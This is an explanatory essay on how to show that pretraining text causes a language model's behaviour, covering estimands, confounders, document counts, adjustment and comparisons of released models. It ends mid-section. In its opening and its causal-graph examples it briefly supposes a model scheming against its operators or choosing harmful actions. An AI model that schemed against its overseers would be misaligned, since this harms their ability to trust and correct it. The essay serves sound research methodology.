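# How to establish that pretraining content causes a language model's behaviour

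## What it means to say that pretraining content caused a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next across a very large collection of documents, its corpus. Developers then train the network further to serve as an assistant. People often explain a finished model's behaviour by pointing to the corpus. They suggest, for example, that a model associates some professions with men because the corpus does, or that a model schemes against its operators because the corpus contains decades of fiction about scheming machines. These explanations are causal claims, because they imply that the same model would have behaved differently if it had been trained on different text. Usually nobody has trained that other model to check.

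### From corpus to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network, most of them from web pages, books and code. After each batch, the developer adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer users. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, points out that a base model may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in the text it learned from.

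Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected or special-purpose text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, typically through supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to prepare them for long documents. Post-training uses far less text. Šekrst puts the example dialogues at around 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. The content of the stages can also overlap, as the Olmo 3 team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining,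 so anyone making a claim about "pretraining content" should specify which stage they mean.

Many such explanations rest on a count, such as the document hit rate or co-occurrence. The document hit rate is the share of a corpus's documents that match a keyword, phrase or pattern. If 3,000 out of 10 million documents contain "rogue AI", the phrase's hit rate is 0.03 per cent. Co-occurrence is how often two terms appear in the same document or passage. Both counts measure the corpus rather than any model, and neither accounts for whether a document endorses, mocks or merely mentions a phrase.

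### What Pythia and OLMo release

Outsiders can only count text they have access to, so this research relies heavily on open-data suites, families of models whose developers publish the training corpus along with checkpoints, saved copies of a model at points during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite designed for such studies. It has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), with each size trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Every size received the same text in the same order for about 300 billion tokens, and 154 checkpoints of each model are public. A script rebuilds the contents of every batch, so a researcher can establish what text a given checkpoint had received. This matters even for simple counts, because the Pile is about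 334 billion tokens long by Pythia's own tokenizer, and the models trained on the full version may never have reached some of it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints may not match the published data order.

A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights, its data order or both, and a different seed gives a different model. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs to the original Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

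The OLMo models extend the same openness to post-training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues release the exact tokens of each base-model stage, the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text behind the pretraining mix, the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the post-training data. For questions about AI in particular, it matters that, as Šekrst notes, the Pile predates the spread of assistant transcripts, whereas OLMo 2's pretraining corpus includes them.

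### The effect as a difference between corpora

Write D for the corpus a developer used and D′ for an alternative. Let Y(D) be the behaviour of a model trained on D, as some test measures it, for instance the share of prompts on which the model chooses a harmful action. The causal effect of moving from D to D′ is

E[Y(D′)] − E[Y(D)]

where E is the average over seeds and the rest of the training recipe stays fixed. If models trained on D choose the harmful action on 12 per cent of prompts on average, and models trained on D′ on 9 per cent, the effect is −3 percentage points. The notation comes from the potential-outcomes framework in statistics, which Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply to decisions in model development, the make-up of the corpus among them.

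The definition needs two corpora because a cause has an effect only relative to another cause, as Holland (1986) insisted in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. The claim that "fiction about rogue AI made the model scheme" has no definite meaning until someone says what the corpus would have contained instead. Holland also named the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that each unit receives only one treatment, so we never observe its outcome under the other. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. Likewise, a training run uses either D or D′.

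A researcher with the code, the data and enough money can repeat a training run from the same random weights, using D′ instead. Hardly anyone outside the developer can do this for a large released model. Other researchers have to estimate the result of training on D′ from other models, other documents or other points in training, relying on assumptions that justify the substitution.

We average over seeds because training is partly random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, which the corpus shapes. A single model trained on D may therefore differ from a single model trained on D′ only by chance. Averaging over seeds addresses this problem, but it can miss a change in how much the models vary. In a toy regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose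 removal changed the mean prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. For a rare and dangerous behaviour, such a change could matter more than a change in the mean.

An average over seeds describes a training procedure rather than any particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes this from the question of how one specific trained model would have differed if it had been trained on different data with the same randomness. Someone investigating an incident with a deployed model probably wants the answer to that question, while someone choosing the next corpus wants the average.

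### What "the effect of content X" can refer to

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to measure. "The effect of content X" can refer to at least four estimands, depending on how D′ differs from D.

If a researcher deletes X from the corpus, either the training run gets shorter or other text fills the gap. Arnold, Berrie and colleagues (2020), in *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data*, work through the same problem for parts of a fixed total. A day has 24 hours, so an extra hour of sitting must replace an hour of something else, and researchers can estimate only the effect of that exchange. Likewise, deleting X from a training run with a fixed token budget amounts to replacing X with a little more of everything else.

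If researchers replace content X with other text, the effect they measure depends on the text they choose. Replacing stories about treacherous machines with stories about loyal ones removes one influence and adds an opposite one, whereas replacing them with recipes only removes one. A study could find a large effect with the loyal-machine stories and none with the recipes, and both results would be correct.

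The effect of adding more of X depends on how much the corpus already contains. A model may learn something from the first thousand documents and nothing new from the next thousand. For the same reason, removing X from a corpus with a lot of similar material may change little, even if adding X to a corpus without such material would change a lot.

Finally, a researcher can rewrite X, keeping the documents but changing one feature of them. Biderman and colleagues did this when they switched most pronouns to feminine forms in the last part of Pythia's training. *Social Priors* (2026) applies the idea to whole corpora, using matched sets of four documents that present the same scenario under four different descriptions of the world. After quality control and balancing for length, 13,008 sets remained, and each of the four corpora had about 11 million words. Because the scenarios match and the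 lengths nearly do, a difference between models trained on two of these corpora suggests an effect of the described world rather than of topic or quantity.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes a closely parallel debate about obesity. Hernán and Taubman held that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined, because lowering people's weight through exercise may have different results from lowering it through liposuction. The article objects that this reasoning would stop epidemiologists from treating states like obesity or high blood pressure as causes, which they have long done successfully. That objection is weaker for text, because people edit corpora and a researcher can always specify which edit they mean.

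Being specific about the edit also makes clear which version of a treatment the estimate describes. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, warn that when a treatment comes in several versions, the estimate averages over whatever mix of versions the data contain. A keyword filter for "AI takeover" would match novels, news reports and safety papers, so any effect it had would be the effect of filtering all of them together.

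None of these definitions requires a cause to be the only cause. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) edits stretches of training data, retrains models on them, and defines a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled edit. The behaviour does not have to disappear, and the paper's own edits left part of the models' factual knowledge and gender bias unexplained. A null result also does not fully rule out X as a cause, because two bodies of text may each be enough to produce a behaviour, and removing only one of them would then change nothing.

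### A causal graph for corpus content

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. A small graph is enough for questions about a corpus. An arrow runs from content X to the base model, another from the base model to the finished assistant, and a third from the assistant to the behaviour that a test records. Arrows run to X from the world, which people write about, and from the corpus builder, who decides which sites to crawl, what to filter and what to repeat. Arrows also run from both of these to all the other text in the corpus, and from that text to the base model. Another arrow runs from the builder to post-training, since the same organisation often does both jobs, and a final one runs from post-training to the assistant.

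A confounder influences both the content and the behaviour, so the two can be correlated even if the content doesn't cause the behaviour. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) draw a causal graph for factual questions. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" may pick the place that appears most often alongside his name, or it may have learned from sentences that state his birthplace. Facts about the world influence both how often the name and place appear together and what those sentences say, so we can't tell which explanation is right from a correlation between co-occurrence counts and answers.

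Developers' choices are also confounders. A developer who filters heavily for toxic text may also put more effort into post-training, and its models' polite behaviour would then correlate with a clean corpus whichever of the two caused it. The filtering itself may also remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, as Frauen and colleagues note, so a corpus with less toxic text can also differ in which English speakers it represents.

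The base model's tendencies are a mediator, meaning a step through which pretraining content affects the assistant. Post-training determines how much of those tendencies survives. The effect of X on the base model and its effect on the assistant are therefore separate estimands. Post-training may erase a difference that was plain in the base models or bring out one that was hard to see. It can also be the main source of a behaviour. Šekrst counted the stock phrases in which chatbots deny being conscious and found them almost absent from the pretraining corpora of Pythia and OLMo 2 but common in the example dialogues. Across OLMo 2's released stages, supervised fine-tuning made first-person AI language the default, and preference tuning then suppressed claims to consciousness. Together, the counts and the stage-by-stage comparison are good evidence that these denials originate after pretraining,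 at least in models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Represented but misread* (2026) also uses OLMo checkpoints to follow changes from the base model through each later stage.

Analysts usually adjust for variables to remove confounding, but *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* describes how adjusting for a mediator masks the effect that runs through it. Pretraining affects an assistant through its base model's behaviour, so comparing only assistants whose base models behaved alike hides that effect. The effect also depends on whether post-training stays the same for both corpora. A laboratory can apply one recipe to both base models, but a company that noticed a worse base model would probably tune it harder, and the effect on its product might then be smaller than the laboratory's estimate.

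Interference occurs when documents given to the model for one purpose change the outcome measured for another. Goetghebeur and colleagues give the example of infants, where one baby's weight does not normally depend on how another is fed, but can in closely confined settings where infections pass between them. Documents in a training run can interfere with one another because they all adjust the same weights. If a researcher inserts passages about fifty invented people into one run and tests what the model knows about each, the passages about one person may make another easier or harder to learn. Comparing separate models trained on D and D′ avoids this problem because it compares whole runs.

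Identification means showing that the data at hand, together with stated assumptions, determine the causal effect. If they don't, more data of the same kind won't help. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an AI judge that favours long answers, with no unbiased human grades to check it against, where collecting more scores only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A study identifies the effect of X by closing every route on the graph that links X to the behaviour through their common causes. One way is to measure the confounders and compare cases where they are the same, but readers must then believe that the graph leaves out nothing important. The other is to set X directly, ideally at random. Bulbulia (2024) explains in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* that randomisation balances potential confounders across the groups, including those nobody thought to measure.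 Elazar and colleagues call retraining on altered data the classic way to show causation, and use adjustment only because retraining large models is so impractical.

### The ideal experiment

The experiment that would settle a claim about X with the fewest assumptions compares models trained on two corpora that differ only in X. Researchers state in advance whether the difference is a deletion, a replacement, an addition or a rewriting. They train several models on each corpus, pair the runs by seed, and keep the architecture, number of tokens, settings and, as far as the edit allows, document order the same. They test the base models, put all of them through the same post-training, and test them again. The average difference within pairs estimates the effect of X, and the variation among pairs indicates how much of that difference could be due to chance.

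Comparing models whose training differs only in the content in question would take several pretraining runs at millions of dollars each for commercial models, but Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, came close to this at small scale. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters, using four versions of the data and eight seeds. For each seed, the four versions produced bit-identical weights up to step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch with a row containing a 194-token passage of fluent prose about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters, while the control runs kept the ordinary text. Fifty steps later, at all eight seeds, models that had received a fluent passage predicted it better than models that had received the other fluent passage. The difference was 0.044 nats (a unit of prediction error) for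 the passage about the real person and 0.039 for the one about the invented person.

By the end of training, the experiment detected no difference for either passage. The evidence that the learning faded is stronger for the invented person, where the experiment could have detected a remaining difference of 0.025 nats. For the real person, the smallest detectable difference was 0.079 nats, well above the effect measured at fifty steps, so some or all of that effect could have persisted undetected. The estimand should therefore specify when the effect is measured as well as the edit.

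So does the property that the edit changes. The real person, Jimmie Nicol, appears four times in the training corpus, and the invented one, Gizmo Harrington, never does. But the passage about Nicol is also the true one. Speck and Shepard registered their comparison as a test of truth and later redescribed it as a test of whether the subject appears in the corpus. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate truth from presence in the corpus. Separating them would take at least one more passage, such as a false one about Nicol.

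## What document counts show, and when adjustment makes them causal

The easiest way to connect a corpus to a model's behaviour is to choose terms that stand for some content, count the documents or passages that contain them, and check whether the behaviour varies with the counts across test items. This requires access to the corpus and the finished model, but no training. The result is a correlation, and turning it into a causal estimate requires assumptions about everything else that differs between common and rare terms.

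### Counting numbers in the Pile

In an early study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested the arithmetic of three models trained on the Pile. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the corpus. Then they wrote multiplication questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", pairing first numbers below 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50, and averaged each model's accuracy for each first number. Finally, they ranked the first numbers by frequency and subtracted each model's accuracy on the rarest tenth from its accuracy on the most common tenth.

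With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, answered 35.9 per cent of the questions correctly, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 77.6 percentage points. It must have answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly for the most common numbers and fewer than a quarter for the rarest. The gap grew to 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number appeared close to the correct answer. On addition questions, accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the gap was 16.8 points. The gap disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number, once the prompt contained eight examples.

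GPT-J-6B's accuracy at multiplication differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with either number, so the gap is good evidence that GPT-J-6B had not learned a general procedure. This doesn't show that frequency caused the gap, because common numbers are often small or round, and it is easier to multiply by 10 than by 83 however often each appears in text. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and warned that they might not have eliminated every confounder. Kandpal and colleagues later tested a similar correlation by retraining a model.

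Comparing extremes also shows little about how much frequency matters across all items. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) counted short sequences ending in the correct answers to benchmark questions in 25.7 billion tokens sampled from an OLMo model's training mixture. Answer frequency was the best predictor of how the model's preference for the correct answer changed between 83 billion and 2.46 trillion tokens of training. But it accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained.

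### What a search misses and what it wrongly catches

A correlation with a document count is informative only if the count measures the content in question. Keyword searches often catch unrelated text. When Ettinger and colleagues removed benchmark questions from Olmo 3's midtraining data, they matched the full text of multiple-choice answers, because the letters A to D alone produce too many false matches. They also read examples to choose a threshold that balanced false matches against missed ones.

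Even trivial differences in form can make a search miss text. Šekrst searched Dolma, a public pretraining corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, for "I don't have time", once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. She found about 496,000 instances with one kind and 438,000 with the other, so a search for only one would have missed about half.

Paraphrases are harder to find. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts similar wording, so it can match a test question about Alice's 8 pens with a corpus passage about Alice's 5 pens. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used numerical representations of text to compare the meaning of benchmark items with that of a 1 per cent sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, then had a language model judge a sample of the closest matches. But a broader search also returns false matches. For one benchmark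 of logic puzzles, most of the close matches that were not duplicates were far simpler puzzles of the same type.

Document counts ignore stance, so a sentence that quotes a claim to reject it adds as much to the count as one that asserts it. Negated sentences count too, so "Paris is not the capital of Germany" is a co-occurrence of Paris and Germany. Šekrst ran into the problem with quotation when she used text patterns to classify model outputs. Her patterns labelled 72 continuations from one model as assertions, but when she read them, she found that each was only quoting a sentence from its prompt.

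Stance can matter even more than wording. OLMo 2's preference data consist of better and worse answers, and Šekrst's counts include both. A phrase that appeared mainly in the worse answers could therefore have a high count even though training pushed the model away from it.

A press release copied to 500 websites adds as much to a document count as 500 articles by different writers, but the copies offer much less variety. Ignoring the copies would still understate the model's exposure, because it processes every copy that remains in its training data. A document hit rate also gives the same weight to a novel that mentions a topic once as to an essay devoted to it.

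Random errors in document counts usually weaken a correlation, but errors related to the behaviour can create one. For this reason, *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) treats mistakes in automatic text labels as part of the causal analysis. For example, an English keyword list undercounts content in other languages. If the model also performs worse in those languages because it was trained on less text in them overall, the count will predict performance even if the content has no effect.

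### What a near-zero count can rule out

Šekrst's counts of chatbot phrases are most useful where they are lowest. In occurrences per billion tokens, they include the following:

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
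| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The Pile has no instance of "as an AI language model" in 383 billion tokens, so no model can have copied the phrase from it. This conclusion needs no adjustment for confounders, because it does not compare common items with rare ones. It only requires that the search cover the relevant variants of the phrase and the corpus the model was trained on. The second condition is less certain for OLMo 2, because Dolma is a substitute for its actual training mixture.

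A near-zero count for a phrase does not rule out that related text influenced the model. Reported speech such as "the chatbot said" appears 1,415 times in Dolma. When OLMo 2's base model described itself as an AI in the first person, 74 per cent of the cases came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. The model may therefore have learned a chatbot character from pretraining even though the stock phrase was almost absent from the data.

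A higher count cannot establish that content had an effect. Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to pick up the stock denials during pretraining, because Dolma includes assistant transcripts and 742 instances of "as an AI language model", but the model did not pick them up. She gave the base model the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens, "feelings" had a share of 0.0013 and "access" had 0.96. Fine-tuning on the example dialogues raised the share of "feelings" to 0.25.

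Another of Šekrst's results shows why the comparison has to go item by item. She compared the probabilities that models assigned to sentences like "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". On average, the base model gave the first-person sentences higher probability, and fine-tuning reversed this. First-person openings were also relatively rarer in the fine-tuning data than in Dolma, so the averages were consistent with corpus frequency causing the reversal. A frequency explanation also predicts a positive correlation between the shift in the text and the shift in the model, but across the seven sentence pairs she could check individually, the correlation was −0.38. The agreement between the averages is therefore weak evidence that frequency caused the reversal, although seven pairs are too few to show that it had no effect, and Šekrst drew no conclusion.

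### Matching a corpus's whole vocabulary to a test

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared entire vocabularies instead of chosen phrases. If P(w) is a word's share of the corpus and Q(w) its share of a benchmark, their measure is the unigram cross-entropy:

−Σ Q(w) log P(w)

The measure is low when the words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. The study trained models of three sizes on samples of four web corpora. For the largest models, with 3.36 billion parameters, the measure ranked three corpora in the same order as accuracy did on all eight benchmarks plotted. This held even where the results contradicted the corpora's reputations. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, led on science questions but trailed C4, an older web corpus, on four tests of everyday common sense. Its vocabulary matched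 the science questions more closely than C4's did, but matched the common-sense tests less closely.

Kim and colleagues call this relationship an association because the corpora also differ in genre and curation. Random samples from the same corpus had almost the same word match and similar accuracy, so nearly all the informative variation came from differences between a few corpora.

To go beyond correlation, they ranked the documents in one corpus, DCLM, by how much each improved the match with seven benchmarks. They then trained new models on 70 billion tokens drawn from the full corpus or from the top 80, 60, 40 or 20 per cent of documents. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each narrower selection, by about 14 percentage points per bit of improvement in the match, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no clear trend.

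This is causal evidence that selecting documents this way raises accuracy on the chosen tests, but weaker evidence that word frequencies are responsible, because documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary also tend to share its topics and style. Another selection method improved the match in FineWeb-Edu by 0.12 bits but left the accuracy of the 3.33-billion-parameter models unchanged at 62.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute much of that method's weaker performance to a bias related to document length.

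Benchmark questions copied into the training data could also have raised both the vocabulary match and the accuracy. To check, Kim and colleagues removed DCLM documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark, repeated the selection and retrained. The gain from selection fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points, so verbatim copying explains a minor part of it, although the check would have missed paraphrased questions. The measure also ranked corpora incorrectly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English, so a vocabulary match is a poor guide to some abilities.

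### A gap with no effect behind it

A raw document count can mislead. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 200 facts. Half are easy, perhaps because the model can guess the answer from a person's name, and people happen to write about the easy ones more often.

| | Easy facts | Hard facts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent in the corpus | 80 facts, 90% correct | 20 facts, 30% correct | 78% |
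| Rare in the corpus | 20 facts, 90% correct | 80 facts, 30% correct | 42% |

The model's accuracy is 90 per cent on easy facts and 30 per cent on hard ones, whether the facts are frequent or rare. But 80 per cent of the frequent facts are easy, compared with 20 per cent of the rare ones, so accuracy is 36 points higher on frequent facts even though frequency has no effect here.

Adjustment removes the accuracy gap between frequent and rare facts by giving both groups the same mix of easy and hard facts. Accuracy is 90 per cent on easy facts and 30 per cent on hard ones, and half of all the facts are easy. The estimated accuracy if every fact were frequent is therefore 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 per cent, and it is the same if every fact were rare.

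Confounding can even reverse a trend. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, using artificial languages generated from random automata. These automata are simple machines that write strings of symbols by moving between states with fixed probabilities. In one version of the experiment, they let the automata write freely and recorded how often a chosen symbol occurred. In the other, they forced the text to contain an exact number of occurrences. They trained small networks on each text and measured how well the networks learned the symbol's use.

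Error fell as a symbol's count rose when the researchers set the count, but when they only observed it, error rose until the symbol had about 250 occurrences and then fell. Automata that seldom produced the symbol without intervention were easier to learn, so networks trained on their text did well despite the low counts. These networks and languages are far simpler than those in commercial use, but natural text has many more properties that could vary with a count.

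### Backdoor adjustment in Elazar and colleagues' study

The calculation that removed the gap in the invented example is an instance of backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here X is the property of the corpus, Y is the behaviour and z is a value of the confounders, such as easy or hard. The expression do(X) means that a researcher sets X rather than observing it. The formula takes the behaviour within each stratum, or group of items with the same z, and averages across strata, weighting each by its share of all items. It gives the causal effect if holding z fixed blocks every route between X and Y that runs through a common cause.

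Elazar and colleagues applied this formula to their graph for factual questions, using language models that fill in a missing word. The graph starts with facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object (Paris, capital of, France), and with patterns that express a relation in words. Facts influence how often a subject and an object appear together. Facts, patterns and these co-occurrences all influence which sentences the corpus contains. The corpus shapes the model, and the model and the prompt produce the prediction. Each missing arrow is also an assumption that one thing does not directly affect another.

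They tested three shortcuts that a model might use:

- **Exact match.** The model repeats the object from a training sentence with the same wording as the prompt. The confounders in the formula are the fact, the pattern and the co-occurrence count.
- **Pattern and object.** The model chooses the object that appears most often with the pattern, whoever or whatever the subject is. The confounder is whether the complete sentence appears in the corpus.
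- **Subject and object.** The model chooses the object that appears most often in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the prompt asks. The confounder is the co-occurrence count, which they grouped into five ranges.

The estimate of the subject–object effect compares the object that appeared most often with each subject to the next most common one. For example, the web browser Safari appeared in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. The study also used 194 "anti-patterns", such as "[X] is not located in [Y]", which call for the same type of answer as the original prompts but usually a different answer. A model that keeps giving the most common object for these prompts is probably not responding to the prompt's meaning.

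The 32 models were two versions of BERT, 25 retrained copies of BERT that differed in their random starting weights and data order, four ALBERT models and a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves. All had learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The estimated effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
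| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 BERT copies (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| Four ALBERT models (range) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

If the assumptions hold, being the object that appears most often with a subject added, on average, 18.54 points to the chance that BERT-base would predict it. Across the 25 BERT copies, the subject–object effect averaged 57.64 points for questions about capitals but only 1.93 for places of birth. RoBERTa had the same training data but relied more on the pattern than on the subject, so the effect of a corpus statistic also depends on the model trained on the corpus.

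In untrained models with random weights, the subject–object effects were all within half a point of zero, so the calculation alone is unlikely to have produced the effect in trained models. The same comparison gives less support to the pattern–object results, because an untrained ALBERT model had an effect of 3.58 points, larger than the 3.10 points of the trained ALBERT-base.

### Where the adjustment can fail

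The 25 BERT copies gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.58 points for the subject–object effect. This makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out confounding, because every copy learned from the same corpus. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the conditions for interpreting such data causally. Within each stratum, nothing else may affect both the treatment and the outcome. Each stratum must contain both treated and untreated cases. The treatment must also be defined well enough that the observed outcomes can be used in place of the hypothetical ones.

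No test on the same data can establish the first condition, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Names are one possible confounder. A person with an Italian name is likely to appear in sentences about Italy, and a model may also infer Italy from the spelling of the name. Co-occurrence would then predict the model's answer even if the model never used it. The wording of the training sentences is another possible confounder. A model that answers "France" to "Paris is not the capital of [blank]" may be relying on how often Paris and France appear together, or it may have learned the fact from sentences that state it and failed to account for the word "not". An imaginary model that always answered correctly had a subject–object effect of only 0.23 points, so learning the facts could not by itself produce the results, but learning them and failing to account for negation could.

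A sensitivity analysis would have helped here. It calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for an estimate, but Elazar and colleagues left it to future work. Nadkarni and colleagues later took a more direct approach by changing co-occurrences in the training data.

Adjusting for a measured confounder can still leave some confounding if its values are grouped too coarsely. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, but both counts fall into the top range, "more than 1,000", so the formula treats them as equal. Narrower ranges would reduce this problem but leave fewer cases to compare in each.

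That trade-off bears on the second condition, positivity. If all the hard facts in the invented example were rare, we could not estimate how a model would do on frequent hard facts with any formula. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) warns that positivity is especially fragile when the confounders are text. The more features of a document a researcher holds fixed, the more completely those features determine whether it contains the term in question. For example, it would be hard to find documents that match stories about AI takeover in topic, style and vocabulary but never mention AI takeover.

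A measure of difficulty may partly result from frequency. Suppose a researcher judges difficulty by how well other models answer each question, and those models learned from similar web text. If frequency makes facts easier for models, adjusting for this measure removes some of the effect the researcher wanted to estimate, as adjusting for a mediator does. Difficulty ratings from people who had not seen the models' answers would be safer, though people also find familiar facts easier.

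For the treatment to be well defined, the estimand has to specify how the count for a fact is raised. A researcher could add plain statements of the fact, passing mentions of it or copies of one page, and a model may learn different amounts from each.

### What a hit rate would need

The most common argument from counts is weaker than any of these studies. Someone searches a corpus for a theme, finds it in, say, 0.03 per cent of documents, and links this to something one model does. One hit rate and one behaviour give no correlation to measure or adjust. Studies that link word associations in a corpus to a model's social biases at least have many words to compare.

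For counts to support a causal conclusion, all of the following would have to hold:

- The search covers the text on which the developer actually trained the model, up to the checkpoint under test, and readers have checked a sample of the matches for meaning and stance.
- The study has many items whose counts differ, and it measures the behaviour separately for each.
- The researcher has stated what change in the corpus the estimate describes, including what kind of text would raise or lower the count.
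- A causal graph, which the researcher can defend on grounds other than the results, identifies the common causes of the counts and the behaviour. The study measures all of them accurately, and none is itself a result of the counts.
- Every stratum contains items with high counts and items with low counts.
- There is little interference between items. Otherwise, differences between items within one model may not predict what would happen if a developer removed all such text at once.
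- The test uses the model named in the conclusion, whether that is a base model or an assistant.

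## Comparing released models trained on different corpora

Researchers can use document counts to compare items within a single model. They can also compare two released models, one trained on a lot of some content and one trained on little, by giving both the same test and attributing the difference in behaviour to the content. The models already exist, so the researchers don't have to train any. But developers rarely change only one thing between models, so models that differ in this content usually differ in many other ways too.

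### Pythia against OLMo

Suppose an OLMo model agrees with users' false statements more often than a Pythia model does, and a researcher blames the assistant transcripts in OLMo's corpus. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, predates those transcripts. The researcher can match the models on size, since Pythia has a 6.9-billion-parameter model and OLMo has a 7-billion-parameter one. But *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists 0.3 trillion training tokens for the Pythia model and 2.5 trillion for the first OLMo model of that size. By the common approximation that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the OLMo model used more than eight times as much compute.

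Released models can differ in all of the following ways, and each can bias a comparison:

| Difference | Which way it can push the result |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so the larger model's corpus gets undeserved credit. |
| Number of tokens | Longer training usually raises scores and gives rare content more chances to have an effect. |
| Tokenizer | Either way. It changes how much text fits into a given number of tokens and how the model represents words and numbers. |
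| Architecture | Either way, usually by a few points at most. |
| Crawl date | A later crawl contains newer facts, more published test questions and more text by and about chatbots. |
| Quality filtering | Selecting educational pages raises scores on knowledge tests. Removing toxic text can make a model politer but less familiar with some dialects. |
| Deduplication | Removing copies reduces verbatim recall and any advantage from leaked test questions. |
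| Midtraining | It raises scores on whatever the developer selected text for, such as maths, code or following instructions. |
| Exposure to the test's format | It raises scores on tests in that format, even if the model knows nothing more about the subject. |
| Post-training | It can hide a difference between base models or create a new one. |

Models can be hard to match when their tokenizers differ. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture and data mixture, each with a different existing tokenizer. Every model received about 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text with a tokenizer that splits text into single bytes and 471 gigabytes with Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer. Giving every model the same text would have meant training some for far more steps than others, which the researchers considered the worse problem.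 *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that average performance differed by up to 5 percentage points between tokenizers in another set of models.

Pythia's tokenizer was trained on the Pile, so the corpus also affects the model through the tokenizer. This influence counts as part of the corpus's effect only if the estimand compares the Pile with an alternative corpus that has its own tokenizer.

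### One gap, several unknowns

Two models that differ in several ways do not identify the effect of any one difference. Even if the effects simply add up, the gap between models A and B is

Y_B − Y_A = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_k

where each b is the contribution of one of the k differences. That is one equation with k unknowns. If OLMo agrees with false statements 12 points more often than Pythia, the assistant transcripts may account for all 12 points and longer training for none. It may be the other way round, or the transcripts may lower the rate by 8 points while longer training raises it by 20.

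Estimating the separate effects of k differences between models requires at least k + 1 models, and more in practice because each model's behaviour also varies by chance. The differences must also vary separately across those models.

### Exposure to the test's format

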